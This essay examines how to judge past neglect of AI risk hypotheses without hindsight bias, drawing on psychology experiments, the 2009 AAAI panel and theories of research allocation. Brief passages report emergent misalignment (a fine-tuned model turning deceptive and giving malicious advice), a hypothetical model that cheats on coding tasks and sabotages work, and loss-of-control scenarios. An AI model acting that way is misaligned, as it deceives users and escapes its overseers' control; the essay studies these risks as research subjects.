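# Judging past neglect of AI risk hypotheses without hindsight bias

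## What does it mean to say that a field neglected a risk?

AI safety is the effort to prevent and reduce harm from artificial intelligence. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, uses the term broadly to cover technical controls, organisational processes and governance standards. Navaie uses "alignment" for the narrower technical problem of keeping the objectives and behaviour of highly capable systems acceptably compatible with human values, even under worst-case conditions.

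People in the field often look back and say that they overlooked something. In the interviews for *Big Picture AI Safety*, 17 experts discussed the community's past and present mistakes. They commonly cited too much reliance on theoretical argument and too little contact with outsiders, but there was no consensus. Such claims are hard to check. "We neglected that risk" can mean that nobody had the idea, that people had it and rejected it, or that they were busy with something else, and it doesn't specify who "we" were.

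### A short history of the field

In the 2000s only a handful of people worked on AI safety, most of them around the Singularity Institute, a small non-profit whose offices in 2011 were four apartments in downtown Berkeley. It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues describe the institute's aim as reducing the risk of a catastrophe from an "intelligence explosion". The idea goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who proposed in 1965 that machines would one day be smart enough to make themselves smarter, and would then far surpass human intelligence.

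Funding came later. According to *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), a tally of budgets, MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford did almost all the work in 2014, spending $1.75 million between them. Spending roughly doubled to $3.3 million in 2015 and again to about $6.6 million in 2016, by which time more than 50 organisations had some AI safety programme. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* had come out in 2014, and philanthropists had started to pay for research. When the Future of Life Institute, another non-profit, invited proposals in 2015, the funder Open Philanthropy contributed $1,186,000 (Open Philanthropy 2017). The tally is rough because it relies on guesses about company salaries and leaves out computer scientists who worked on related problems, such as software verification, without thinking of themselves as part of AI safety.

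By 2025 about 1,100 people worked full time at organisations devoted to AI safety, roughly 600 of them on technical research. That estimate misses many academics. The large AI companies have their own safety teams, and governments have set up safety institutes. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) lists research among the core functions of these institutes, with those of the United States and Britain the most committed to technical work. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to sort 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences and found that safety research rose from 0.5% of accepted papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025.

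### Neglect, take-up and vindication

A **risk hypothesis** is a claim about how AI could cause serious harm that is specific enough to study. For example, "A model that learns to cheat on coding tasks will go on to sabotage other work" is a risk hypothesis because a researcher can train such a model and see whether it does. The claim "AI is dangerous" is too vague to study this way.

**Neglect** means little or no research effort on a hypothesis during a stated period, whatever the reason. The word implies no blame here. The period matters because almost every hypothesis went unstudied at some time. Awareness of a hypothesis doesn't count as research effort. For example, some of the experts in *Big Picture AI Safety* named gradual human disempowerment as a threat. A historian could cite their answers to show that people were aware of the idea, but not that anyone was researching it.

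**Take-up** is the later point at which researchers and funders begin serious work on the hypothesis. **Vindication** is later evidence that the hypothesis was true, or that it deserved the effort. Take-up doesn't establish vindication. A field can take up a hypothesis because a funder changed its mind or because the experiments became cheap, and hundreds of people can study a hypothesis about a catastrophe for years without settling it. But it is easy to confuse the two and conclude that because everyone studies a hypothesis now, those who ignored it were wrong.

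Loss of control, for example, covers scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people cannot regain it, or can do so only with extreme losses. Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener worried about it, the Singularity Institute made a version of it its main concern, and most leading developers now test their models for relevant capabilities. Yet expert opinion on its likelihood still "varies greatly", according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, from experts who consider such scenarios implausible to those who take human extinction seriously as an outcome.

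Forecasts of AI catastrophe in general are no more decisive. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a panel of AI experts estimated the chance that, by 2100, an AI-related catastrophe will kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median estimate was 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid.

Numbers like these are why the definition of vindication has two halves. If the chance of the danger is 10%, research on it is very worthwhile even in the nine cases out of ten where nothing happens. A hypothesis may also turn out true without having deserved much effort earlier, because nobody could have done anything useful about it at the time.

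### Four reasons why a hypothesis goes unstudied

Sometimes a field neglects a risk because nobody has thought of it. In early 2025 the alignment researcher Owain Evans and colleagues reported "emergent misalignment". They gave a well-behaved language model a little extra training on code with hidden security flaws, and found that it became deceptive, gave malicious advice and sometimes praised the Nazis. In an interview, 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, Evans said he knew of no theory that had predicted this. Before publishing, the team ran a small survey of researchers who had not seen the result, and they did not expect it. Afterwards, some people on Twitter said they had expected it all along. *On Emergent Misalignment* takes the view that most of them were misreporting what they had expected, which psychologists' experiments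 on hindsight make plausible.

A single dated document stating the hypothesis would refute the claim that nobody had thought of it, and neither a small survey nor one expert's memory can rule out such a document. If the claim holds up after a search, the field had no warning to ignore. A critic can still object to how the field looked for new dangers, for example because it drew its ideas from too few kinds of people.

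Considering a hypothesis and judging it false is different from never considering it. In 2008 the president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, convened a panel of leading researchers to think about the long-term effects of their work. They read earlier writing on the intelligence explosion, discussed it for months by email and phone, and met at Asilomar in California in February 2009. *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) records "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion and about large-scale loss of control. Because the panel considered the danger and its judgement was written down at the time, a critic has to show that its reasoning was bad.

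"Judged false" also oversimplifies the record. The same panellists wanted more research on verifying the behaviour of complex systems, and some wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" so that its likelihood could be studied. Bart Selman, who co-chaired the panel, later described its mood in milder terms. In *Intelligence Explosion*, he recalls a feeling that developments needed careful study but had "no high urgency", which is closer to a low priority than to a rejection. Where a later recollection differs from a document written at the time, the document deserves more weight.

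A field can also accept that a harm is possible, or even that it is already happening, and give it low priority. In 2023 a journalist asked the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton about the risks of language models that the computer scientist Timnit Gebru had written about. Silva quotes Hinton's reply that machines replacing humans as the leading intelligence was "a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination". Hinton was ranking the threats, not denying that discrimination happens. Judging such a ranking requires evidence of how severe people thought each harm was, how much they thought research could help, and what they worked on instead. A critic may dispute these estimates or the values behind them. Silva mostly disputes the values, arguing that the usual definition of catastrophe already determines whose suffering counts.

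The oddest case is a hypothesis that people call important but don't work on. The 2017 funding tally comes close to an example. *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* notes that outsiders were moving into near-term AI policy with little output so far, and that there was "even less work on medium-term implications of AI". Non-technical work in general had fallen behind, probably because it was harder to say how someone should train for it. The example is imperfect because some work was being done, the gap covered a broad area rather than one hypothesis, and the view that it mattered is one writer's. To prove such a case, a historian would compare statements that the hypothesis was important with budgets, job openings and publications from the same years. The criticism would then fall mainly on funders and employers, because the gap could have persisted even if each researcher had a good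 reason to work on something else.

### Blind spots and reasonable choices

Two terms for neglect are more judgemental. A **shared blind spot** is neglect that comes from an assumption most of a group holds and does not examine. **Reasonable prioritization** is neglect that a well-informed, careful group could have chosen given the evidence and resources of the time. The same neglect can be both, though people tend to treat them as opposites, because the first term is about how the neglect came about and the second is about whether there were good grounds for it. For example, a group can ignore a subject out of habit when a careful group would also have ignored it.

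A field can also neglect a risk first because of scarcity and later because of an unexamined assumption. In 2014 two organisations with $1.75 million could study only a few hypotheses, and anyone in their place would have left most of the list untouched. MIRI's technical agenda at the time put little emphasis on deep learning, the method of training large neural networks on data that today's leading models use. Defenders of the agenda point out that there were no highly capable general-purpose models to experiment on, so theory was the best work available. Critics answer that useful experiments didn't need such models, since a strong open-source Go program existed from 2017 and researchers could have started probing it for weaknesses years before they did. If both sides are right, scarcity justified the choice for a while and an unexamined picture of what advanced AI would look like may have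 prolonged it, so a single verdict on the whole decade would be wrong about part of it.

### Was it a mistake, was it unreasonable, and is anyone to blame?

An accusation of neglect usually runs three questions together, and the 2009 panel is a convenient case for pulling them apart.

Whether the choice was a mistake in its effects depends on what happened afterwards and on what would have happened otherwise. If the panel had called for a large research programme on loss of control, work done in 2009 would have come before anyone had built a modern language model. It might still have helped with the systems of the 2020s by training people and clarifying concepts, or it might have gone into designs that nobody ever built. It would also have taken effort away from other work, and any benefit has to be weighed against that loss.

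Whether the choice was unreasonable depends only on the evidence available in 2009. Horvitz and Selman describe a field making steady progress, at a pace its scientists found somewhat disappointing. Selman attributes the change of mood five years later mainly to machine perception starting to work, which the panel could not have observed. This supports the panel's choice, though Selman is explaining a judgement he shared. But the argument about self-improving machines never depended on the current rate of progress, and slow progress in 2009 was weak evidence about where the technology would end up.

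People can be blamed only if they had some responsibility in the matter and could have acted differently. The case for blaming the panel over its main question looks weak, since its members read the literature and wrote down what they thought. Their advice on communication is more open to criticism, because they proposed telling the public that radical outcomes were unlikely and turning attention back to shorter-term challenges. Experts who reassure people take on more responsibility than experts who merely work on something else, because the reassurance discourages others from investigating the risk.

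Whether a choice was reasonable, whether it did harm, and who was at fault are separate questions. A choice can be reasonable and still do great damage, or be careless and do none. A community can also act unreasonably without any member being clearly at fault, as when each member assumes that someone else has checked.

### Who counts as the field?

The panel also shows that a charge of neglect can be true of one group and false of another. Leading AI researchers in 2009 can fairly be said to have neglected the intelligence explosion hypothesis, since they were sceptical of it and gave it little of their time, but the Singularity Institute existed to work on it.

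Today the boundary between AI safety and AI ethics causes the most trouble. The two fields developed separately. According to *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), safety began with a focus on alignment, and its technology-centred outlook sidelined complex social effects. Ethics grew out of older work on the social impact of algorithms and gained momentum when deployed systems began to cause visible harm. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, mapped co-authorship across 6,442 safety and ethics papers from 2020 to 2025. They found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field, and that 5% of the papers supplied more than 85% of the links between the two. But co-authorship doesn't capture all contact between the fields, since a safety researcher may read the ethics literature closely without ever writing with an ethicist.

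A risk missing from safety papers may be well covered in ethics papers. Silva reports that 11% of safety papers mention harms that affect society directly, against 78% of ethics papers. Part of that gap comes from how the papers were sorted. Silva assigned each paper to exactly one class, and the definition of ethics research included discrimination and other harms to people and groups, so a paper mainly about racial bias could hardly be classed as safety research. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of peer-reviewed work that used a wider definition, found that safety research addressed a broad range of risks and disputed the idea that the field is mainly about extinction. Using paper counts to show neglect therefore requires first deciding which research belongs to the field.

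Work in other disciplines further complicates the charge of neglect. Economists have long studied what automation does to wages and employment, and political scientists have studied coups for decades, but that doesn't mean they studied the risk hypothesis itself. A theory of why soldiers obey or refuse a plotter's orders doesn't cover a plotter who can replace the soldiers with machines. Until someone extends the theory to that case, the hypothesis about AI remains unstudied. But the existing theory makes the extension much easier, so a safety researcher who never looked at it has less of an excuse.

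## How much does knowing the outcome distort the verdict?

Anyone who judges the 2009 panel today knows what happened in the following years, which the panellists did not. **Hindsight bias** is the tendency to judge an event more foreseeable after learning that it happened. Psychologists' experiments since the 1970s give a rough idea of how large the error is and what reduces it, though there is a serious argument that part of it isn't an error.

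### The founding experiments

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff ran the classic experiments. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted 2003), he gave students in Israel a 150-word passage about an obscure war, Britain's campaign against the Gurkhas of Nepal, which began in 1814. The passage included facts that favored each side. The Gurkhas were few but brave, and the British commanders had no experience of mountains. One group estimated the chances of four possible outcomes from the passage alone. Four other groups read an added sentence saying that one of the outcomes had happened, a different one for each group, so the sentence was false for three of them.

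| Outcome | Average estimate without an outcome | Average estimate from those who read that it happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate, no peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff repeated this with other groups and other events, including a near-riot in Atlanta and two psychotherapy cases. In all 24 comparisons, people gave the reported outcome a higher probability, by 10.8 percentage points on average.

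Knowing the outcome also affected which facts the students thought mattered. The passage mentioned that British officers had learned caution "only after sharp reverses". Students who had read of a British victory rated this detail's relevance at 5.78 on a seven-point scale, while those who had read of a Gurkha victory rated it at 4.11. This may be the more worrying result for a historian of AI safety, because anyone searching old papers for warnings has to decide which sentences count as warnings, and knowing the outcome affects that choice.

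Fischhoff then asked new students to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome. Their estimates were still 9.2 points too high on average. The gap was 8.7 points when other students guessed the answers of those who didn't know the outcome, a task close to that of a critic judging past researchers. The effect varied from case to case, however. Students trying to ignore a British victory over the Gurkhas put its probability at 29.8%, almost the same as the 29.4% from students who hadn't been told of it.

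People also misremember their own forecasts. In *I Knew It Would Happen*, Fischhoff and Beyth (1974) asked students to give probabilities for fifteen possible outcomes of each of President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union, such as Nixon meeting Mao. Between two weeks and nearly eight months later, they asked the students without warning to write down the same numbers again. For events they believed had happened, about three-quarters of the students tended to remember higher probabilities than they had given. The share was 67% after two weeks and 84% after several months. By the line Fischhoff and Beyth fitted to the answers, a student who had given 20% to an event and later believed it had happened would typically remember saying about 61%. A researcher who sincerely recalls worrying about a danger ten years ago may therefore be wrong.

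### How large the effect is

Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, pooled 122 studies and called the overall effect small, with a correlation of 0.17. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, pooled 95 studies and found an average difference of 0.39 standard deviations. The earlier correlation converts to about 0.35 on that scale, so the two analyses nearly agree. If the estimates follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.39 means the average person who knows the outcome gives a higher estimate than about 65% of the people who don't, so the distortion is real but the two groups overlap a lot.

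In *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, Chen and colleagues (2021) repeated Fischhoff's experiment, this time with 890 people, on ignoring the outcome and found a larger difference, 0.60. However, FORRT's catalogue of replications, in its entry *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, lists two later attempts, from 2024 and 2025, as failures. These don't outweigh the pooled evidence, but they are a reason not to treat the bias as a constant to subtract from any judgement.

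Experts cannot assume they are immune either. In their research review *Hindsight Bias*, Roese and Vohs (2012) note that Christensen-Szalanski and Willham linked expertise to a smaller bias, while Guilbault and colleagues, who used more studies and defined expertise more strictly, found no relation.

### "I said so", "it had to happen", "I knew it"

Roese and Vohs divide the bias into three components. The first is distorted memory of one's own view, as in the Nixon experiment. The second is a sense that the event was inevitable, which comes mostly from explaining it and gets stronger with a better story. The third is a sense that one could have foreseen the event. Roese and Vohs admit that the evidence for separating the three is thin, but the division is useful because a person can have one without the others. Someone who joined the field in 2024 has no old opinions to misremember but can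 still feel that the dangers of the 2020s were bound to appear.

Hindsight bias also affects how people judge surprising events, and surprise can make the bias worse if people find an explanation that makes the event seem unsurprising. Emergent misalignment surprised the researchers Evans's team surveyed, but a student who learns about it today along with a neat explanation may struggle to see why they were surprised.

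How inevitable an outcome looks also depends on the date being judged. *Hindsight bias redefined* reports four experiments in which people estimated the likelihood of an ending at successive points in a video or short story, with and without knowing how it ended. Comparing the two sets of estimates shows the size of the bias at each point instead of giving a single overall figure. The method suits accusations of neglect because the complaint is usually that a field should have known by a certain year.

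### Judging the decision by its result

A critic who works out exactly how likely a danger looked at the time can still show **outcome bias**, which means judging the quality of a decision by a result that the decision-maker could not have known.

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students at the University of Pennsylvania to rate medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a 55-year-old man has a painful heart condition. Surgery would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy by five years, but 8% of patients die from the operation. His doctor goes ahead. The students knew about the 8% risk in both versions, but they rated the decision 0.85 on average when the man survived and −0.05 when he died.

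Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students whether outcomes ought to count. Seven said no, but all seven showed the bias anyway. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the experiment with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version of a case. The outcome shifted evaluations by 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations, and by 0.64 even among people who said that outcomes should not count.

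Another of Baron and Hershey's experiments is closer to the problem of neglect because it involved a rejected option. Students rated, from −30 to 30, a person's choice between a certain $200 and an 80% chance of $300, decided by a fair roulette wheel. When the person took the $200, the average rating was 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won, even though the person got $200 either way. A neglected hypothesis is also a rejected option, so researchers can expect to be judged more harshly when the work they passed over turns out to have been valuable, however sensible their choice was.

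### A flood in Duluth

The experiment most like a judgement of past neglect is a mock trial. In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (Kamin and Rachlinski, 1995), 76 Stanford undergraduates listened to half an hour of recorded testimony, with slides, about a drawbridge built by the city of Duluth. The city must decide whether to pay an operator through the winter, when nobody uses the bridge, to raise it if ice or debris threatens to dam the river. The operator would cost $100,000 a year, and a flood would do $1 million of damage.

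With these numbers, the precaution is worth paying for if the chance of a preventable flood is above 10% a year. American lawyers call this rule the Hand formula, after Judge Learned Hand. Under it, failing to take a precaution is negligent if its burden (B) is less than the probability of the harm (P) times the size of the loss (L).

The evidence pointed both ways. The river had reached dangerous levels in five of the past 60 years, but had never reached the height of the new bridge. An engineer from the city's disaster commission described how ice or loose boats could lodge under the bridge. The commission had recommended in a memo that the city consider an operator, but its chairman called the engineer overzealous. One dock inspector had not seen a boat break loose in winter in ten years. A retired inspector claimed to have seen four or five in forty years, but couldn't say when.

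Twenty-five students heard all this as a planning hearing, before any decision. The other 51 heard it as a trial, in which the city had not hired the operator, a barge had got stuck under the bridge the first winter, and the owner of a flooded bakery had sued. The judge told them to use only the information available when the city made its choice. In the planning hearing, 24% of the students wanted to hire the operator, but 57% of those at the trial held the city liable for not hiring one.

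The experiment has weaknesses. The students decided without discussing the case as a jury would, and a trial invites people to assign blame in a way that a planning hearing doesn't. Some students may also have picked a verdict first and then a probability to match. Those who held the city liable put the annual risk at 17.8% on average, only slightly above the 15.9% given by planners who wanted the operator. Still, the case closely resembles neglected research, with a dated warning, a limited budget, and colleagues who had reasons to doubt the person who gave the warning.

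Hindsight probably distorts verdicts about AI safety more than it did the Duluth students' verdicts, for two reasons. The students were given the cost, the damage and the 10% threshold, whereas a critic of AI safety has to guess all three. Many critics also know of no disaster, only that researchers now take a hypothesis seriously. None of the experiments above tested whether knowing that experts later changed their minds has the same effect as knowing that a disaster occurred. It seems likely to have some effect, since people can also fit a change of mind into a tidy story.

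### What helps

Warning people about hindsight bias doesn't help much. In the Duluth trial, 25 of the 51 students heard the judge say that hindsight is always 20/20 and that they should think of ways things could have gone differently. Of these, 56% held the city liable, compared with 57.7% of the students who weren't warned. According to Kamin and Rachlinski, earlier researchers had also failed to reduce the bias by urging people to try harder or paying them for unbiased answers.

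Making people give reasons for other outcomes works better. In one study that Roese and Vohs describe, physicians learned the correct diagnosis of a case and then had to give a reason why each competing diagnosis might have been true. This reduced the bias but did not remove it. Roese and Vohs also cite Slovic and Fischhoff (1977) as evidence that the method helps with scientific results, where people who learned the result of an experiment became too confident that it would come out the same way again. FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises* records that Chen and colleagues reproduced this bias, though not the remedy, with 608 people and a difference of 0.40. Kamin and Rachlinski suspect that their own instructions failed because the students only had to imagine alternatives, whereas people in the successful studies had to state them.

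Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002) and later researchers found that listing two ways things could have turned out differently reduced hindsight bias, but listing ten increased it. Ten are hard to think of, and people took the difficulty as a sign that nothing else could have happened. Roese and Vohs recommend stopping at two or three.

The kind of alternative matters as well. An alternative such as "If only they had listened to the critics, we would be safe" picks out a single satisfying cause and tends to strengthen the bias. Someone judging the 2009 panel would do better to write down how machine perception might have kept disappointing people for another twenty years, or how the most capable systems might have remained narrow tools.

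Hiding the outcome from whoever is judging would eliminate hindsight bias. Kamin and Rachlinski discuss splitting trials for this purpose but see enormous practical difficulties, since a jury in a negligence case can guess that something went wrong. The outcome is also hard to hide in patent cases, where courts must decide whether an invention was obvious before anyone made it, and in AI safety, where everyone competent to judge has followed the news.

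### When hindsight is evidence

The philosopher Brian Hedden argues in *Hindsight Bias is not a Bias* (2019) that learning that something happened is often a good reason to think the earlier evidence pointed towards it. If he is right, some of the upward revisions that this section has so far treated as mistakes are reasonable.

A later judge rarely has all the evidence. A railway employee, for example, knows things about a stretch of track that no juror will hear. Evidence points towards the truth more often than away from it, so a derailment suggests that the people working there had more signs of danger than the court file contains.

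Hedden's other reason applies even to a judge who has every document, because people can be unsure what the documents support. For example, you might analyse data on a chemical and a rare cancer but be unable to remember how to write one step of the formula. One version of the step gives an exposed person a 99.9% chance of getting the cancer, and the other gives 0.1%. If you then learn that an exposed person got the cancer, you should be far more confident that the data supported 99.9% all along.

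The Duluth case shows how much revision this justifies. Popular estimates of the annual flood risk included 5% and 15%. If a juror thinks each figure is equally likely to be the correct reading of the evidence, the juror's average is 10%. A flood is three times as likely if 15% was correct, so learning that one happened shifts the odds from 1:1 to 3:1 in favor of 15%. The new average is a quarter of 5% plus three-quarters of 15%, or 12.5%.

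The general rule, if *s* is the probability that the evidence supported and the judge trusts that evidence to be reliable on average, is:

justified revision = variance of *s* ÷ average of *s*

In Duluth, the justified revision is 0.0025 ÷ 0.10 = 0.025, or 2.5 percentage points. A juror with no doubt about how to read the evidence should not revise at all. A quiet winter would have lowered the average only from 10% to 9.7%. In a close case, a justified revision of 2.5 points can move a juror's estimate across the 10% threshold and change the verdict.

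The same rule makes Fischhoff's result look less damning. With four outcomes, the average starting estimate is 25%. A rise of 10.8 points would be justified for students torn between a reading of the passage that supported about 9% and one that supported about 41%. After 150 words on an unfamiliar war in Nepal, that much doubt isn't absurd. Fischhoff conceded in 1975 that nobody can say for certain what the right probability of a one-off event was. *Hindsight bias*, Fischhoff's later introduction to this work, describes the tasks as a way to tell the bias apart from genuine learning. But asking people what they would have said doesn't fully separate the two, because people who are unsure can reasonably treat the outcome as a clue.

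Kevin Dorst's *Only Fools Avoid Hindsight Bias* (2024) turns this last point into a general argument. If you are unsure how confident you were, and you trust your judgement to track the truth at least a little, then learning that an event happened should raise your estimate of your earlier confidence. Some readers objected that people have no truer opinion hidden behind an honest forecast. Dorst accepts that the argument fails when people know exactly what their earlier judgement was. Historians of a field therefore have a practical reason to look for written forecasts before asking people what they remember.

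Hedden's defence has limits. Hedden grants that people can revise too far, or revise to protect their self-esteem. The defence also doesn't cover outcome bias when the odds are known, because the result of a roulette spin gives no information about whether the bet was wise. And it can't explain why listing ten alternatives instead of two should change anyone's mind, since the person has learned nothing new about the event.

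The Duluth calculation is evidence about the city's judgement only because 5% and 15% were two readings of the same evidence, and a careful official might have found the right one. If they had instead been two possible states of the river that nobody could have told apart, the jury would have learned something about the river from the flood, but nothing about the city's judgement. Fischhoff and Beyth illustrate this with an urn that holds an unknown mixture of red and blue balls. Someone draws two red and two blue, putting each one back, so the chance that the next ball is blue is 50%. It is blue, which raises the estimate above 50%, but 50% was still the right estimate before that draw. Similarly, much of what AI researchers have learned since 2009, such as when machine perception would start to work, improves today's estimates without showing that earlier ones were poorly judged.

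Learning that a field later took up a risk hypothesis justifies even less revision than learning that the disaster happened. Suppose a field eventually takes up 80% of true risk hypotheses and 40% of false ones. If a judge is again undecided between 5% and 15%, learning that the field took up the hypothesis raises the average from 10% to about 10.2%. A larger revision would be justified if researchers took it up because they reread the old evidence and found it stronger than they had thought. These calculations also assume that nobody chose the case because of its outcome, but people tend to remember the warnings that came true.

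### The opposite error

Critics can allow for hindsight bias without forgiving every miss, because the bias doesn't show that anyone was innocent. Kamin and Rachlinski point out a possible "foresight bias", in which people underestimate dangers because those dangers haven't happened yet. The gap between 24% and 57% in their experiment shows that knowing the outcome changes the verdict. Because the experiment had no true flood risk to compare the answers with, it can't show which group was closer to the truth.

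Studies disagree about whether a bad outcome makes hindsight bias stronger or weaker, and Roese and Vohs suggest it depends on whether the person judging was in control. People who felt in charge of a failed project tend to say they could never have seen the failure coming, which clears them of blame. Bystanders tend to say they knew the project would fail, which makes them look clever. If the same holds for AI safety, people who ran laboratories and grant programmes will excuse too many misses as unforeseeable, and commentators who had no decisions to make will excuse too few.

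Excusing every missed danger as bad luck is unfair, and it also gives researchers no reason to change how they look for dangers. Fischhoff thought it unjust to harshly criticize people for errors in a fallible system without doing something to improve the system.

The claim that a harm was unforeseeable therefore needs evidence, just as the claim that people should have foreseen it does. Duluth could not have called its flood unforeseeable, because its own disaster commission had described in a memo how ice and debris under the bridge might cause one. The city's only real defence was that the flood had been too unlikely to justify spending $100,000 a year to prevent it.

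## When is it right to leave a plausible risk unstudied?

Duluth had to decide whether one precaution was worth the money. Researchers face a harder choice, because there are many possible dangers and the same few people could work on any of them. Studying one hypothesis takes time away from others. A critic therefore has to show that research on a neglected hypothesis would have been more useful than some of the research people did. It isn't enough that the hypothesis was plausible, or that studying it would have been useful.

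The value of adding one more researcher depends on how likely the hypothesis is, how bad the harm would be, how far research could reduce the harm at that time, and how many people are already working on it. Anyone judging a past decision must base all four estimates on information available by a set date, the **evidence cutoff**. For the AAAI panel, the cutoff would be 2009.

The relevant estimates are those a well-informed, careful group could have made at the time, whether or not anyone made them. Careful groups would have disagreed, so more than one choice will usually be reasonable. Neglect is unreasonable when no defensible set of estimates supports it.

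### Believing a hypothesis and working on it

People often leave an idea unstudied because they don't believe it, but disbelief alone is a poor reason. In 1977 the philosopher Larry Laudan distinguished between accepting a theory, which means treating it as true, and pursuing it, which means working on it. Duerr and Fischer (2025) explain in *Rationally warranted promise* that pursuit is exploratory. It includes stating an idea more exactly, working out its consequences and testing it, none of which requires believing the idea.

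The 2009 panel considered both whether to accept the hypothesis of an intelligence explosion and whether to pursue it. It was sceptical about the hypothesis, but some members asked for further study. Anyone defending the neglect that followed has to explain why so little of that study happened, and the panel's scepticism alone doesn't explain it.

Physicists have had a similar argument about string theory, which has many supporters and little experimental evidence. The philosopher Cabrera argues that both camps confuse reasons to believe the theory with reasons to keep working on it. Some critics accuse string theorists of betraying the scientific method, and some defenders want to broaden the method, but neither response is necessary if the theory is merely worth pursuing.

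Past success is a bad test of what deserves pursuit. *What Should We Do in Science?* points out that a new research programme can't have had much success before anyone develops it. Laudan suggested judging a theory by how fast it has recently been solving problems. Duerr and Fischer object that a slow rate may only mean that few people are working on it. General relativity stagnated from about 1925 to 1955, so by Laudan's measure it wasn't worth pursuing during those years, but it then revived with great success. Similarly, a lack of worrying findings is weak evidence against a risk hypothesis that nobody has studied.

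Duerr and Fischer prefer to weigh the expected gain in knowledge against the cost of getting it, an idea they take from the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. Peirce published an economic model for choosing research projects in 1879. In *Charles Sanders Peirce's economy of research*, Wible (1994) thinks this model may be the first piece of modern scientific research in economics. Peirce's *Economy of Research* states the rule in words. A researcher should begin with the study that offers the best return and continue until its return falls to what a second study would offer at the start. The researcher should then continue both until their returns fall to what a third would offer.

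Each improvement in the precision of knowledge also takes more resources than the last and is worth less. Peirce concluded that some subjects may not be worth investigating at all. So even a community that takes every hypothesis seriously can be right to leave some completely unstudied.

### Why a field should spread its effort

People can easily miss one consequence of Peirce's rule when they all agree on which danger is most important. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), the philosopher Philip Kitcher imagines chemists trying to find the structure of an important molecule, either by X-ray crystallography or by guessing and building models. They all agree that a chemist working alone is more likely to succeed with crystallography, so they all use it, and they still haven't found the structure.

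To find the structure quickly, the chemists should have asked where one more chemist would make the most difference, but each asked which method was better. The hundredth crystallographer adds very little, because the other 99 will already have tried most of what crystallography can do. The first model-builder may add more, even if model-building is less likely to work.

Kitcher also thinks two scientific communities in the past were better off for having a few holdouts. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists seemed to have shown that no force could be strong enough to move the continents, but Alexander du Toit and a few other geologists continued to work on continental drift. In the 1790s, Joseph Priestley and a handful of chemists were still trying to save the theory that burning things release a substance called phlogiston. Du Toit turned out to be right and Priestley wrong, so Kitcher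 isn't judging the holdouts by whether their theories were correct.

Someone still has to do the work that everyone considers less promising. Kitcher thinks ambition can help. If there is a prize for finding a molecule's structure and everyone is using crystallography, a chemist may have a better chance of winning by switching to a less popular method. But this fails when a method needs many people before it produces anything. Nobody gains by switching alone, so everyone stays, even though a group that switched together would have done well. The head of a laboratory can solve this by moving a whole group at once. A hypothesis may therefore go unstudied for years even though each individual researcher is behaving sensibly, and the people to criticize are those who could have moved a group.

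The comparison with risk research is imperfect because Kitcher assumes that people will recognise the right answer when someone finds it. A proposed structure can be checked against the data, but researchers may study a hypothesis about a catastrophe for a decade and still disagree about what they have learned. This makes the benefits of spreading effort harder to see, both for the researchers and for anyone judging them later.

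### How many people does a minor hypothesis deserve?

Suppose *x* people working on a hypothesis produce value equal to *w* × ln(1 + *x*). The weight *w* combines the hypothesis's probability, the stakes and how far research could help. The logarithm, ln, means each new person adds less than the one before. Going from 100 to 200 people adds about as much as going from 10 to 20.

There is some reason to expect returns like these. *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty* (Cotton-Barratt, 2014) gives a formula for the expected benefit of working on a single problem when nobody knows how hard it is. If people are unsure even of the order of magnitude of the effort required, each doubling of effort adds a roughly equal chance of success. In a later post on a "law of logarithmic returns", Cotton-Barratt extends the argument to whole fields. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher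 noticed in 1978 that first-rate discoveries arrive at a steady rate while the resources spent on science grow exponentially, which is what logarithmic returns would produce. New drug approvals in the United States have followed the same pattern.

Now let a field of *N* people divide itself among several hypotheses so as to get the most value in total. Moving a little more time to hypothesis *i* adds value at the rate

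*w*ᵢ ÷ (1 + *x*ᵢ).

In the best division, this rate must be equal for every hypothesis that has anyone working on it. If it weren't, moving someone from a low-rate hypothesis to a high-rate one would increase the total. This is Peirce's rule in algebra. Call the common rate *r*, so that 1 + *x*ᵢ = *w*ᵢ ÷ *r*. Adding this up over the *m* hypotheses that get people, whose weights sum to *W*, gives *N* + *m* = *W* ÷ *r*, and therefore

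*x*ᵢ = *w*ᵢ × (*N* + *m*) ÷ *W* − 1.

If the answer for a hypothesis comes out negative, it gets nobody, and the calculation has to be repeated without it.

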